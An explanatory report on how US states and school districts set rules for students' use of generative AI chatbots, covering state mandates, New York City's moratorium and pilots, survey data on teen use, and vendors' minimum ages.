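# School district AI policies and the oversight of minors' chatbot use

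## How school AI rules are made and how students reach chatbots

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content in response to a user's instructions. Students mostly use it through chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini that answer requests in ordinary language. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, school systems have been writing rules on who may use these programs, at what age and for which work. In the United States, school districts, the local public bodies that run groups of schools, write most of these rules under state and federal law. They often leave the hardest decisions to teachers.

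A school AI policy binds staff and students, and a student who breaks it can face discipline, while guidance is advisory and a school can ignore it without penalty. A document's title and length don't reliably show which kind it is. States and districts use "framework," "guidebook" and "roadmap" fairly freely. Illinois published 409 pages in July 2026, all of them advisory, according to the directory of state documents maintained by Playlab, an education AI organization. Ohio's statute is two short paragraphs and binds every district in the state.

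### Who writes the rules

Washington has mostly promoted AI in schools and left the limits to others, as Education Week (2026) reported. An executive order of April 2025 set up a task force and directed resources to teacher training. Three older federal laws still apply whenever a school puts a child in front of a chatbot:

- The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) governs the online collection of personal data from children under 13.
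- The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) governs the privacy of student education records.
- The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) governs internet filtering and safety policies in schools and libraries that take certain federal money for internet access.

Congress passed the newest of these in 2000, so anyone applying them to a chatbot has to reason by analogy.

States have done more, though how much more depends on what is counted. Playlab lists 40 states with official guidance or policy as of September 2026. *Which States Require Schools to Have AI Policies?* (Bushweller, 2025), which Education Week updated in November 2026, counts at least 11 that have enacted a comprehensive policy. Most of the gap is probably due to states that advise districts without requiring anything of them. Requirements also differ. Some states only tell districts to have local guidelines,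 while others prescribe much of the content, according to *Students Are Experiencing AI in Very Different Ways. Is That a Problem?* (Vilcarino, 2026).

Ohio's mandate is close to the bare minimum. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Artificial intelligence policy* (2025), every district, community school (Ohio's name for a charter school), and STEM school had to adopt an AI policy by July 1, 2026. The statute doesn't specify what a local policy must contain. It required the state education department to write a model that districts may adopt, and the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce (2025) released one on December 30, 2025. That model, the department's *AI in Education* (2025), bars tools that the district hasn't approved and otherwise calls for teachers to specify what is acceptable for each assignment.

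The Idaho Statutes' *Policy adoption* (2026) section requires each district and charter school to have a policy that defines appropriate and prohibited uses of AI, includes privacy safeguards and aligns with a state framework. The law took effect on July 1, 2026. The State Board of Education did not approve the framework until August, and the Legislature still has to approve it, according to Idaho EdNews' *State Board roundup, 8.12.26* (2026).

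Oklahoma's law, which the governor signed on May 12, 2026, is the most detailed of the three. The Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026) gives school boards until the start of the 2027–28 school year to adopt a policy. It also sets terms that boards can't waive:

- Districts must send parents a written list, at least once a year, of every AI tool in use, with its vendor, its purpose and the kinds of student data it collects.
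- Parents may opt a child out of student-facing AI, meaning tools that students use themselves, and the school may not penalize the child for it.
- Schools may not use AI as the primary basis for grades, discipline or promotion.

These laws don't require anyone to use AI. Idaho's state superintendent, Debbie Critchfield, told reporters that people had widely misunderstood the Idaho bill as requiring it, and that "there's nothing in it that compels anyone to utilize AI." The Oklahoma act contains an explicit clause to the same effect. The requirement to adopt a policy doesn't oblige districts to restrict AI either. Under Ohio's statute, a district could meet the deadline with a near-total ban or with a page encouraging AI use.

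Within states, districts tend to delegate decisions about AI. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K-12 School Year*, looked at several of the country's largest districts in August 2026. Many had set general guardrails but left classroom decisions to teachers. They avoided system-wide rules on particular programs and barely addressed use at home. Orange County, Florida, which has over 200,000 students, adopted a policy that summer that makes teachers responsible for classroom guidelines. Miami-Dade's board asked for a tiered framework in August 2025. No such rules have appeared in public, but the district has meanwhile given its high school students Gemini. Houston runs nine campuses with special programming for what it calls an "AI-enabled world," so students under the same district rules may have quite different school days.

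Teachers therefore have much of the discretion, but they seem to get little help with it. Mills Rodrigo cites a 2026 Gallup poll in which only 18 percent of teachers said administrators had given them any formal guidance on using AI tools. *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble* (News From The States, 2026) cites a College Board official who said that only about one in five districts that allow students to use generative AI have a formal policy on it. Ohio's deadline came three weeks after that report, so the share of districts with a policy has presumably risen.

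### Three routes to a chatbot

Most school rules apply to a device, a building or a list of approved products, but students can reach generative AI in ways that don't fit any of these categories.

School systems issue and administer school accounts under a contract with the vendor. Houston's students get an education version of ChatGPT this way. Students or families open personal accounts directly with the vendor, and the school has no control over them. The third route is an embedded AI feature, which is generative AI built into another product, such as a search engine or a reading program. Students who use an embedded feature may not realize they have used something closely related to a chatbot.

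An imaginary tenth-grader in Idaho has a history essay due. In first period she opens a school laptop, signs in to her school account and asks the chatbot for possible topics, which her teacher has allowed. Here the rules work as intended. The district chose the product, signed the contract and decided which students get it.

A student looks up a date on a school device at school, and the search engine puts an AI-written summary above the links. The district's policy should apply, but her teacher's instruction was about chatbot use, and a list of approved chatbots doesn't settle what a search page may display. Definitions can widen this gap. Ohio's model policy excludes auto-complete, minor text predictions and grammar suggestions from "generative AI" because most word processors have them. The exclusion makes sense for a spelling correction, but it's less clear how a teacher should treat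 a button in the same menu that rewrites the whole paragraph.

If a student in Idaho opens her personal chatbot account on her phone at lunch, the district's AI policy still applies, because state law requires it to cover school grounds. The district's web filter doesn't apply if the phone is using the mobile network. Noelle Ellerson Ng of the School Superintendents Association told News From The States that a school can block tools on its own devices and networks, but a single phone from home makes them available again.

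A student at home in the evening pastes her essay draft into a chatbot on her own phone and asks for a better conclusion. The Idaho statute covers school buildings, grounds, activities and school-issued devices, so nothing in that section requires her district to have a rule about this use. State policies generally don't address it either, though a February 2026 draft of Utah's framework adds a principle on AI use outside school on personal devices. When she hands in the essay the next morning, a school rule about what counts as a student's own work applies wherever she did the work, but her teacher sees only the finished essay.

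In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 17-year-old in Massachusetts says she runs her essays through ChatGPT or the writing assistant Grammarly to have them "graded, so to speak," and then edits them. A 15-year-old in Texas switches between ChatGPT and Gemini to write himself practice questions. Whether either student is breaking a rule would depend on the teacher and the assignment, and perhaps on which of these products the district counts as AI.

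### From bans to guidance and back

Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and New York City blocked it on district devices and networks in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland followed. The bans didn't last. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) recounts that New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" the chatbot by May 2023, and that the Los Angeles superintendent was considering a more permissive policy by August.

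Chicago, Houston and Los Angeles all issued AI guidebooks or guidelines in 2024 that heavily emphasized AI literacy, meaning an understanding of what AI is and how it works. One company, AI for Education, has helped more than 40 districts write theirs, including Chicago and Houston, which may be part of why the documents resemble each other. New York was drafting similar guidance in March 2026. Its draft sorted AI uses into red, yellow and green, put nearly all student use in yellow, and let teachers decide how to handle yellow uses. Hundreds of parents testified against it, and the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the draft had "missed the mark."

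Smaller districts acted over the summer. In July, Katy, outside Houston, announced a ban on generative AI tools through sixth grade, and in August, Haddonfield, New Jersey, barred them through second grade. On September 2, New York City announced a moratorium on student-facing generative AI through eighth grade. The moratorium is a ban for a fixed time while officials write a longer-term policy, and it covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of enrollment, according to Klein (2026), *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools*. The same week, Los Angeles blocked generative AI on student laptops and tablets in every grade, which surprised its own school board, according to Dale (2026), *LAUSD students barred from AI use*.

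The 2023 bans named one product, and the main worry was cheating. The 2026 bans cover a whole category of software, and Merod (2026), in *A summer of AI bans in schools*, lists broader concerns behind them: student data, well-being, and doubt about whether AI improves learning at all. Organized campaigns of parents and teachers pushed for the new restrictions in both cities. Those campaigns still exist, so quietly dropping the restrictions, as both cities did with the first set, looks much harder.

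Both restrictions run for the 2026–27 school year. Most districts have nothing like them, but campaigns for limits are spreading. In Chicago, a parent group got half the candidates for the fall 2026 school board election to pledge further limits, including a three-year moratorium. In November, the Massachusetts Teachers Association, a teachers' union, circulated its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* (2026), which includes sample moratorium resolutions for local school committees and sample contract language. If the contract language is widely adopted, collective bargaining could set some of the rules on students' AI use.

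### How many students use chatbots

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 between September 25 and October 9, 2025. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report that 64 percent use chatbots and 54 percent have used them for schoolwork, with a margin of error of 3.3 points.

Pew asked teens whether they "ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai." Those who said yes then got a list of purposes, including "get help with schoolwork," and said whether they had ever used a chatbot for each. A student who tried it once therefore counts the same as one who does it every night. Answers to a follow-up question partly separate these students: 10 percent of all teens said they do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21 percent some and 23 percent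 a little. The published questions did not distinguish school accounts from personal ones or cover whether a teacher had allowed the use, which is what a district would most want to know.

Pew's earlier figures for schoolwork were 13 percent in 2023 and 26 percent in 2024. Those surveys covered only ChatGPT, as The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* notes. Some of the rise from 26 to 54 percent therefore comes from a broader question, so the figures don't show that use doubled every year.

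Newer surveys give higher numbers, but they use different questions and include younger children. Common Sense Media (2026), an advocacy group focused on children and technology, found that 86 percent of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 use AI, nearly a quarter of them daily. The survey ran from March 18 to 26, 2026, according to SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026). "AI" is a broader term than "chatbot," so the 86 percent probably includes some use of embedded features that Pew's question would miss. Three-quarters of the children said their school had discussed what they may and may not use AI for.

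In October, NPR reported two more findings. Common Sense Media found that nearly half of 9-to-12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion, although most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. The JED Foundation, a mental health group, found that 90 percent of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 have used a chatbot. These figures are hard to reconcile if the samples are similar, because a group with that many younger children shouldn't reach 90 percent. It seems safest to treat the JED figure as high and to use it more as evidence that chatbot use is common than as an exact rate.

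All of these surveys are American, as is most of the other evidence on school AI rules. The United States has thousands of districts that each adopt their own rules in public, so researchers and reporters have many policies to compare. A country whose education ministry decides for every school may produce only one. Several of the main chatbot vendors are also American and must make their school products comply with COPPA and FERPA. Some findings should still apply in other countries, since students can use phones to get around school filters in much the same way anywhere. Findings about who approves a tool or is responsible for it depend much more on how the United States divides authority among states, districts and teachers.

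## Permitted uses and who decides them

American schools differ on whether a student may ask a chatbot to point out weaknesses in an essay she has drafted. Some allow it, a few would give her a zero, and in many others it depends on the teacher. Chalkbeat (2026) found no agreed definition of cheating with AI. Some states have policies that distinguish using AI to outline or copy-edit an essay from using it to write one, but these policies don't cover every case.

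### What 122 policies allow

*Study* (Britten, 2026), an article on the education news site EdSurge, sorts the published AI rules of 122 districts and schools in 38 states into five levels. The last column of the table below applies each level's definition to the essay draft.

| Level | What the policy does | Share | Feedback on a draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pro-innovation | Promotes AI as a learning tool, teaches AI literacy in the curriculum and gives students open access | 3.3% | Yes, probably with a tool the school supplies |
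| 2. Guided integration | Sets out approved uses in a formal framework that also covers AI literacy, privacy and ethics | 27.9% | Yes, if feedback is an approved use |
| 3. Conditional | Permits AI only when the teacher explicitly authorizes it, and requires students to credit it | 44.3% | Only if this teacher has authorized it |
| 4. Restrictive | Limits AI tightly, to vetted tools or to cases where the teacher permits it, and stresses penalties | 17.2% | Perhaps, but a wrong guess is costly |
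| 5. Prohibited | Bans AI or treats it as plagiarism, with no route to authorized use | 7.4% | No |

The shares correspond to 4, 34, 54, 21 and 9 organizations. About six in ten are at Levels 3 and 4, where a student generally has to check with someone before using AI. That combined figure is more reliable than the split between the two levels, because Britten's definitions of both include policies that allow AI only with a teacher's permission. The levels differ mainly in how much a document dwells on dishonesty and punishment. The article doesn't report whether two people coding the same handbook would have agreed.

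The sample has bigger problems. Britten describes it as structured and doesn't claim that it covers every district. It mixes whole districts with single schools, so one charter school counts as much as a district of 200,000 students. Some state averages also look odd next to the rules of particular districts. Texas averages 5.0, which is possible only if every Texas entry bans AI, yet Houston has an AI guidebook and gives its students ChatGPT. The whole data set has only nine Level 5 entries, so the Texas sample has at most nine. Florida averages 4.5, although Orange County lets students use AI for research and Miami-Dade offers Gemini in its high schools. Britten's conclusions about states and regions are based on these averages and probably shouldn't carry much weight.

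The article also gives two figures for the share of organizations that restrict or prohibit AI, "nearly 30%" in one place and "nearly 25%" in another. The levels add up to 24.6 percent, or 30 organizations, so the higher figure may be a count mistakenly reported as a percentage.

More seriously, the scale treats permissiveness as progress. Britten calls the more permissive policies "progressive," writes that the more restrictive Midwest "lags," and advises districts at Levels 4 and 5 to plan how to leave those levels. Britten acknowledges that some districts limit AI for deliberate pedagogical reasons, but the scale has no category for them. A district that barred chatbots after studying the question for a year would land at the same level as one that only added a line about AI to its plagiarism rule.

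Two other findings from the study don't depend on the scale. Only 15.6 percent of the organizations cite state guidance in their own documents, though 63 percent are in states that have published some. At least three-quarters of the organizations in those states therefore don't cite it. They may be ignoring the guidance or using it without credit, since a district can copy a model policy without mentioning where it came from.

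Students are the main audience of 65 percent of the policies, 22 percent explicitly address both students and staff, and one organization wrote mainly for staff. Britten thinks this is backwards. In most of the districts Britten worked with this year, the greater risks came from adults, who had uploaded copyrighted curriculum to personal chatbot accounts or shared special education records without removing students' identities.

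A study of the twelve largest US districts gives a different impression of the trend. *Governing GenAI through Redefinition, Regulation, and Innovation* (2026), which the peer-reviewed journal *Educational Policy* published online in May, describes school systems as moving from "reactive bans to proactive management." Less than four months later, the two largest of those districts announced new bans. The paper's description was reasonable for 2023 to 2025, but the move away from bans now looks much less settled.

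The Center on Reinventing Public Education at Arizona State University keeps a database of "early adopters," districts and charter networks that publicly report several AI initiatives. The list grew from 40 to 79 in a year. In the 2025–26 edition, 86 percent of those listed train teachers, 78 percent provide guidance and 63 percent support tools for students, but only 27 percent share information about AI courses. Districts are listed because they have such initiatives, so the percentages show what enthusiastic districts do first and aren't representative of districts in general.

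A district can restrict AI while still exploring how to use it. Charlotte-Mecklenburg in North Carolina bans most AI tools, including ChatGPT, from classrooms and teachers' devices, and allows only those it has approved. It has also surveyed its community, set up an AI steering committee and named 30 schools to try AI out.

### Leaving it to the teacher

A good argument for letting teachers decide how students may use chatbots is that teachers know what each assignment is for. If a history essay is meant to test whether students can weigh the causes of the First World War, a chatbot's comments on clumsy sentences do little harm. In a writing class, finding clumsy sentences may be the whole exercise, so a single district rule on such comments will be wrong for one of the two classes.

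As Mills Rodrigo describes Orange County's policy, students may use AI for research but may not submit graded work that AI produced. Neither rule covers a student who writes a draft and asks a chatbot for feedback. If she then accepts eleven of its twelve suggested rewrites, it's hard to say who produced the result, and her teacher has to decide.

Britten objects that students in the same building get very different educations depending on their teacher, and that improvisation replaces strategy. A high school student may also have six or seven teachers, and under a Level 3 policy she has to remember what each one allows. The system works only if each teacher has decided what to allow and told her.

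The surveys suggest that many haven't, or that nobody has helped them to. Mills Rodrigo cites a 2025 survey in which 60 percent of educators said their district's AI policy was unclear, which fits the Gallup finding that few teachers get formal guidance. A survey of 979 science and mathematics teachers, *Emerging Patterns of GenAI Use in K-12 Science and Mathematics Education* (2025), found that 48 percent worked in schools with no guidelines at all. Among teachers whose schools had some, the rules differed widely:

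- 41 percent said that teachers and students could both use AI, with restrictions.
- 22 percent reported permission only for specific subjects or grades.
- 18 percent said that only teachers could use it.
- 17 percent reported full encouragement across subjects.

DeJager (2026) cites a College Board estimate that 84 percent of high school students used generative AI for schoolwork in 2025, but reports that only three in ten schools had rules for it. These numbers are about a year old, and more schools presumably have rules by now, though a policy that a board adopted in June may not have reached classrooms by September.

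Students' own reports are harder to interpret. In a Common Sense Media survey that Mills Rodrigo cites, 44 percent of teenagers said they had received guidance on when to use AI for coursework, and fewer than a third had discussed with a teacher in class what AI is and how it works. The 44 percent is well below the three-quarters in Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey whose schools had discussed permitted uses. Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap, since a warning at an assembly counts as discussing the rules but doesn't tell students how they can use AI on a particular assignment.

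A California middle school principal told Education Week in January 2025 that the lack of a clear-cut AI policy had caused no confusion at the school because only a couple of teachers used AI often. The principal addressed only teachers' use, though, and students may have been using AI more than the principal knew.

Even districts that adopt AI early tend to turn to students late. *Early Adopter Districts and AI* (Berardino, Guin and Dusseault, 2026) draws on a late 2025 survey of 45 early adopters, 38 percent of the 119 districts contacted, and interviews with leaders in 14 of the 45. It describes a "teachers first, students later" sequence, in which districts train staff and win their support before turning to students, who are already experimenting on their own. Many districts also left parents until later, and some met resistance once parents noticed. The sample is small and leans toward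 technology staff, but New York City had much the same experience a few months later on a far larger scale.

### New York City's traffic light

For almost three years after New York lifted its ChatGPT block, many of its schools wrote their own rules. On March 24, 2026, New York City Public Schools (2026) released draft guidance and gave the public 45 days to comment. A task force, a privacy working group and an advisory council that included industry leaders had spent a year working on the draft.

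BK Reader's *NYC Sets Limits on AI Use For Teachers* lists what the draft put under each color:

- **Red (prohibited):** grading, discipline, promotion and placement decisions, writing special education plans, monitoring behavior, and counseling.
- **Yellow (careful judgment):** finding patterns in student data, translating critical messages, adapting materials for students with disabilities or students learning English, and student use of AI.
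- **Green (encouraged):** brainstorming lesson ideas, drafting communications, scheduling, and teachers' own training.

New York City's school AI guidance dealt almost entirely with adults and covered students in two sentences. Students could use AI "for research, exploration, and creative projects," but this required educator guidance, critical evaluation of the output and an age-appropriate context. GovTech's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs* reports that officials were still working on separate advice for elementary, middle and high schools, and on how to design lessons so that AI supports students' thinking rather than replacing it.

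The student with the essay would have learned little from this. Feedback on a short story might count as help with a creative project, but feedback on an analysis of *Macbeth* doesn't obviously count as research, exploration or a creative project. The draft listed "homework and academic integrity" as a topic still under development, so her teacher would have had to decide. High school students in Queens were already asking Gemini how to improve their essays that spring, according to The Star's *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash* (2026).

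Parents told Epicenter NYC that the draft was too ambiguous to comment on usefully. Others objected to the department's premise that "the question is not whether AI belongs in schools." Remapping Debate's *NYC DOE* (2026) replied that this was exactly the question, and that the department was offering a false choice between accepting AI and leaving students to face it alone.

In April, more than 250 education experts called for a five-year moratorium (Fortune, 2026). The draft drew nearly 6,500 comments. In late May, Chancellor Samuels conceded that the department hadn't shown it was "worthy of being trusted to protect young people" (Chalkbeat, *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails*, 2026). In June, 29 City Council members, more than half of the council, asked for an immediate pause in a letter (Fordham, *NYC council members urge pause on AI rollout in schools*, 2026).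 Officials postponed the final version that month. In July, Samuels told schools to stop buying software until the final version was ready, and some principals worried that they would open in September without an electronic gradebook (Chalkbeat, *NYC to ban student AI tools in 2-K through 8th grade*, 2026).

### New York City's moratorium

The policy released on September 2, eight days before classes began, takes most of the decision about permitted uses away from teachers. The moratorium covers all software with student-facing generative AI and applies to children as young as those in the city's program for two-year-olds. High school students may use such software only for purposes the central office has approved, and companion chatbots are banned in every grade.

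All high school students must take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works, its biases and risks, and its appropriate uses. Students in career and technical programs may use AI tools that their coursework requires, under a teacher's supervision. Beyond that there are five pilots, which New York City Public Schools describes with expected weekly use for each student:

| Pilot | What students do | Expected use |
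|---|---|---|
| Quill | Practice close reading and using evidence, in English classes | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Get step-by-step coaching in math, in class and never as homework | 20 minutes a week |
| Brisk Teaching | Work through texts or videos that the teacher chose | 20–40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Use applications built for one assignment and examine their output for bias | 45 minutes a week, two assignments a term |
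| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Develop an AI solution to a community problem over a semester | One period a week |

Any New York City high school can apply for the AI pilots, but each student may join only one. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) caps the pilots at five classes per school and 50,000 students in all, roughly 17 percent of the city's high school students. Under the policy, most of the others get 90 minutes of lessons about AI a year and do not use it in class.

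The exemptions are broad. The policy doesn't apply to assistive technology in a student's disability plan, which the city must provide by law, to the tools that students learning English need, or to the reading and math assessments that students take on computers during the year. The rules for staff barely changed from March. Teachers may still use approved AI tools to plan lessons but not to grade.

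Under this policy, a seventh-grader can't get a chatbot's feedback on her essay at school unless an exemption covers her. In March, her teacher could have allowed it. A tenth-grader could get feedback if her class is in a suitable pilot. Quill is built for work on evidence and claims, and a teacher could probably set up a feedback exercise in Playlab, though only for two assignments a term. The new rules don't clearly allow the Queens students to keep asking Gemini questions, and officials told advocates that the city would shut it off.

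Route Fifty's *NYC's new school AI ban explained*, which reprints Chalkbeat's reporting, found the September policy no more specific than the March draft about AI use outside school, including its use to cheat on writing assignments. Samuels said that teachers had been dealing with this for years and that schools would need parents' support.

Enforcement also falls largely on teachers. Officials announced no clear mechanism for it, and Mayor Mamdani conceded that much of the work would happen in classrooms and schools. Michael Mulgrew, the president of the teachers' union, worried that teachers would have to work out after the fact whether the software they use complies. That may be difficult because the city and its vendors don't always agree on what counts as student-facing AI. Officials said they were disabling AI features in 38 products but didn't publish the list. The mayor's education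 adviser said the most widely used elementary reading curriculum would turn its AI off, but a spokesperson for the publisher said it had no student-facing AI to begin with.

New York would be hard to place on Britten's scale because the scale combines how much AI a district allows with how much thought it has put into its rules. The city bans AI through eighth grade, which suggests Level 5, but it also has a formal framework with approved uses, required AI lessons and a privacy review, which are the marks of Level 2.

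### Chicago and Boston

Chicago still uses the approach that New York abandoned. Playlab's *District & School AI Policies* summarizes Chicago's guidebook by age. Elementary students may interview a fictional character with AI under supervision, middle schoolers may use it for research with oversight, and high schoolers may use it independently for essay feedback. Playlab has a stake in how districts see these tools because it is the vendor for one of New York's pilots.

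Chicago gives the clearest answer on essay feedback. A tenth-grader there can ask AI for comments on her draft if she credits it and uses a tool from the district's approved list. That list leaves out ChatGPT and Claude, and in December the district began blocking unapproved AI products on its network, according to Education Week (2026). New York's March draft promised a public list of approved tools but did not mention essay feedback.

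Boston has focused more on what AI may not do. Its existing guidance lets teachers decide on student use case by case, within grade-level restrictions. In May 2026 officials proposed a fuller policy, which the School Committee had not yet voted on when Playlab summarized it in late June. The proposal would ban deepfakes of real people made without their consent, require approval for every AI tool, and forbid anyone to enter student data into unapproved tools. It would also prohibit using AI as the "sole basis" for a grade or a disciplinary decision. The grading rule is weaker than New York's, which keeps AI out of grading altogether, because a Boston teacher could still count a chatbot's assessment toward a grade.

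Boston also wants every high school student to become proficient in AI, starting with selected schools in 2026–27. A student who wants AI feedback on her draft would still have to ask her teacher whether it is allowed.

### The case for a moratorium and the case against

Supporters of a moratorium say that children need to struggle with hard problems themselves and that schools shouldn't let them use AI to avoid that struggle before anyone knows how it affects them. The evidence so far is mixed. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) notes that some studies found gains from personalized AI tutors, while others linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. The Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, concluded that for now the risks of generative AI in children's education overshadow its benefits.

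Critics of the bans say schools would lose useful help. Richard Buery, who runs the New York anti-poverty charity Robin Hood Foundation, said that educators already use these tools to give students faster feedback, and called a blanket ban through middle school the wrong decision. The department defends New York's own pilots on similar grounds, arguing that a teacher can work closely with one small group while the software supports everyone else in a way a worksheet can't. It isn't obvious why that benefit would start only in ninth grade.

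The tutoring research weakens both positions somewhat. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* reports that the strongest results came from AI that supported human tutors, and that results for AI tutoring alone were much less convincing. In two randomized trials, 40 to 47 percent of students never opened the AI platform, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. If students barely use such tools, banning them does little harm or good. The worrying findings are about students who write essays with AI, and they can do that on their own phones, which district moratoriums don't cover.

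Britten's main argument against prohibition is also that a ban on the school network postpones the problem without solving it. Remapping Debate's counterargument deserves more attention than it usually gets. Schools have always kept out some of the outside world, on the view that what children need while growing up differs from what they will do as adults. Students' access to chatbots at home therefore doesn't settle whether they should spend class time using them. But the article acknowledges that if schools want to protect the work itself, students will have to do much more of their writing in class, and it calls for a wholesale revision of school schedules to make time for this.

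Some doubt that a ban can work even inside school buildings. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, calls a ban technically very difficult because companies keep adding AI to digital tools schools already use. A district that removes general-purpose chatbots but misses a few AI summary buttons still changes what most students do on its laptops, though teachers will spend time arguing about the buttons.

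Employers and technology companies worry more about preparing students for work. Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC and sits on the task force advising the city, praised the policy's guardrails but wants high school students to get more than an hour a week with career-readiness tools. This is a serious argument for high schools but a much weaker one for younger children, since a sixth-grader won't graduate until 2033, when the chatbots of 2026 will be long out of use. The Massachusetts Teachers Association rejects the argument for students of every age. It calls AI literacy a "Trojan Horse" for privatizing and standardizing education, and wants student-facing generative AI kept out of all grades until educators fully understand its risks. That amounts to an indefinite ban, because nobody fully understands the risks of a technology that is still changing.

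The argument for a pause that depends least on the learning research is that once a school system has bought a product, trained its teachers and announced its success, reversing course is painful, so it's easier to wait a year before starting. Remapping Debate points to balanced literacy, a method of teaching reading that New York kept for about 20 years, long after it was clear that the method failed many students. Britten, by contrast, calls prohibition a "holding pattern," often a way to delay a decision when a district doesn't know what it wants.

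A moratorium buys time, which is reasonable if someone uses that time. This is partly why the proposed lengths matter. New York chose one year, the coalition of parents and teachers that campaigned there wanted two, and the experts who wrote in April wanted five, which would last until a current fourth-grader finished middle school. One year is short for measuring effects on learning, but after five years, any study from the first year would describe products that no longer exist.

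In New York City, a Technology in Schools Coalition of students, parents, educators and outside experts is due to recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027, about seven months into the moratorium. The department is developing what it calls a "limited evaluation plan" for the high school pilots. The coalition's task is harder for the younger grades because officials had little data on how much AI the city's schools were using before they banned it, as they admitted in September.

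## Age limits

School systems mostly restrict chatbot use by grade, while chatbot companies restrict it by age. A seventh-grade class usually has both 12- and 13-year-olds, so a vendor's minimum age of 13 can exclude part of the class.

### Where school systems draw the line

New York City's AI moratorium applies through eighth grade. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* gives a developmental reason for it: generative AI in the younger grades "can interfere with human interaction and hands-on learning." The city's new limits on individual screen use loosen with age. They rule it out through second grade, then recommend at most 30 minutes a day in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8. The AI ban's single cutoff is easy to explain, but the developmental argument is much stronger for a seven-year-old than for a 13-year-old, and the city gives no separate reason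 for ending the ban at ninth grade instead of seventh.

The ban also covers outside organizations that teach in school buildings during the day. After-school programs, which other organizations run, will get guidance that matches the policy instead of a ban, so an eighth-grader's access to a chatbot could change at the end of the school day.

The school district in Katy, Texas, bars students from using generative AI chat tools through sixth grade. Seventh-graders may use them only when a teacher directs it, and eighth-graders may use approved tools with a teacher's permission, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Katy ISD restricts generative AI for its students*. Miller (2026) reports in *Katy ISD sets new framework on artificial intelligence use in classrooms* that high school students also need permission. Nearly all of the changes in access therefore happen between the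 ages of about 12 and 14, when students go from being barred from the tools to being able to ask to use them.

Katy's ban covers only chat tools. Its elementary schools still use reading programs with embedded AI features, under a teacher's supervision.

Los Angeles set a minimum age for using generative AI tools until September 2026. Students could use approved tools once they had turned 13, completed lessons in digital citizenship and reviewed the district's responsible use policy, a spokesperson told K-12 Dive. Houston's earlier guidance set the age at 14, according to Houston Landing's *What are the rules for students using AI in their school work*. Students 14 and older needed a parent's consent and a teacher's permission. Younger students could use pre-approved tools for class assignments under staff supervision, so the age limit mostly affected how closely adults had to supervise.

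China's national guidelines, which the Ministry of Education released in May 2025, bar primary students from using open-ended content generation on their own, although teachers may use it in class to support a lesson. Chinese children usually finish primary school at about 12, so the cutoff is close to Katy's. It applies to all schools, whereas American districts each set their own.

These American districts set their main cutoffs between the start of seventh grade, when many students are still 12, and the start of high school. None of these documents cites a study showing that children can use a chatbot well at one age but not a year earlier. Advocates' recommendations fall in the same range. Common Sense Media's *Gemini K–12* (2026) recommends no AI up to age 5, direct supervision from 6 to 12, and independent use from 13 only with clear rules and regular check-ins. Shameka Joyner, an elementary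 school principal in North Carolina, told Education Week that access should also depend on a student's cognitive ability and academic skills. Those probably matter more than age, but a district would struggle to write them into a policy because someone would have to assess every child and defend the result to parents.

A grade limit is much easier to teach under than a birthday limit. Under the old Los Angeles rule, a seventh-grade teacher who planned a chatbot exercise in October would have had some students who could take part and others who couldn't until spring. A grade limit treats the class as one group, though it admits some children who are young for their grade. The main reason to set the limit at 13 is that COPPA's rules on children's data stop applying at that age.

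Some districts adopt the vendor's minimum age. Denton ISD in Texas blocks ChatGPT for students because of the age requirement in ChatGPT's terms of service, according to the district's *AI for Staff* page. A school site's *AI Tools* page lists Gemini as available only to users 13 and older, a minimum that Google no longer applies to school accounts. Using the vendor's limit lets a district avoid arguing about child development, but if the vendor lowers that limit, the district has no reason of its own for keeping younger students out.

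### What the vendors allow

Google has lowered its minimum the furthest. In November 2024 it began letting administrators turn on Gemini for students aged 13 and over, or the applicable age in their country, according to Google's *Expanding access to the Gemini app for teen students in education* (2024). It then opened the chatbot to all its education users after giving districts a period to opt out, according to a notice for New York State schools on LHRIC's *Google Workspace for K-12* page. Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off* now lists the minimum age for the standard school editions as "All ages." Gemini in the Chrome browser and a paid tier with higher usage limits are for adults only.

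In August 2026, a Gemini tab appeared in Google Classroom, a widely used program for handing out and collecting schoolwork. Jiang (2026), in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*, writes that Gemini had until then been turned on only for students 18 and older. That seems to have been the usual setting more than a ban, because Common Sense Media was already testing under-18 school accounts in January. The tab appears only where a district has turned on the Gemini app or Google's study tool, Gemini Notebook, so districts still decide whether students get it, even though Google offers it to "all ages."

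Jiang describes Gemini as the only AI chatbot open to students of every age in American schools. Microsoft's Copilot is available to students 13 and older, but only if an administrator turns it on. Anthropic bars minors from using Claude and limits its classroom product to teachers.

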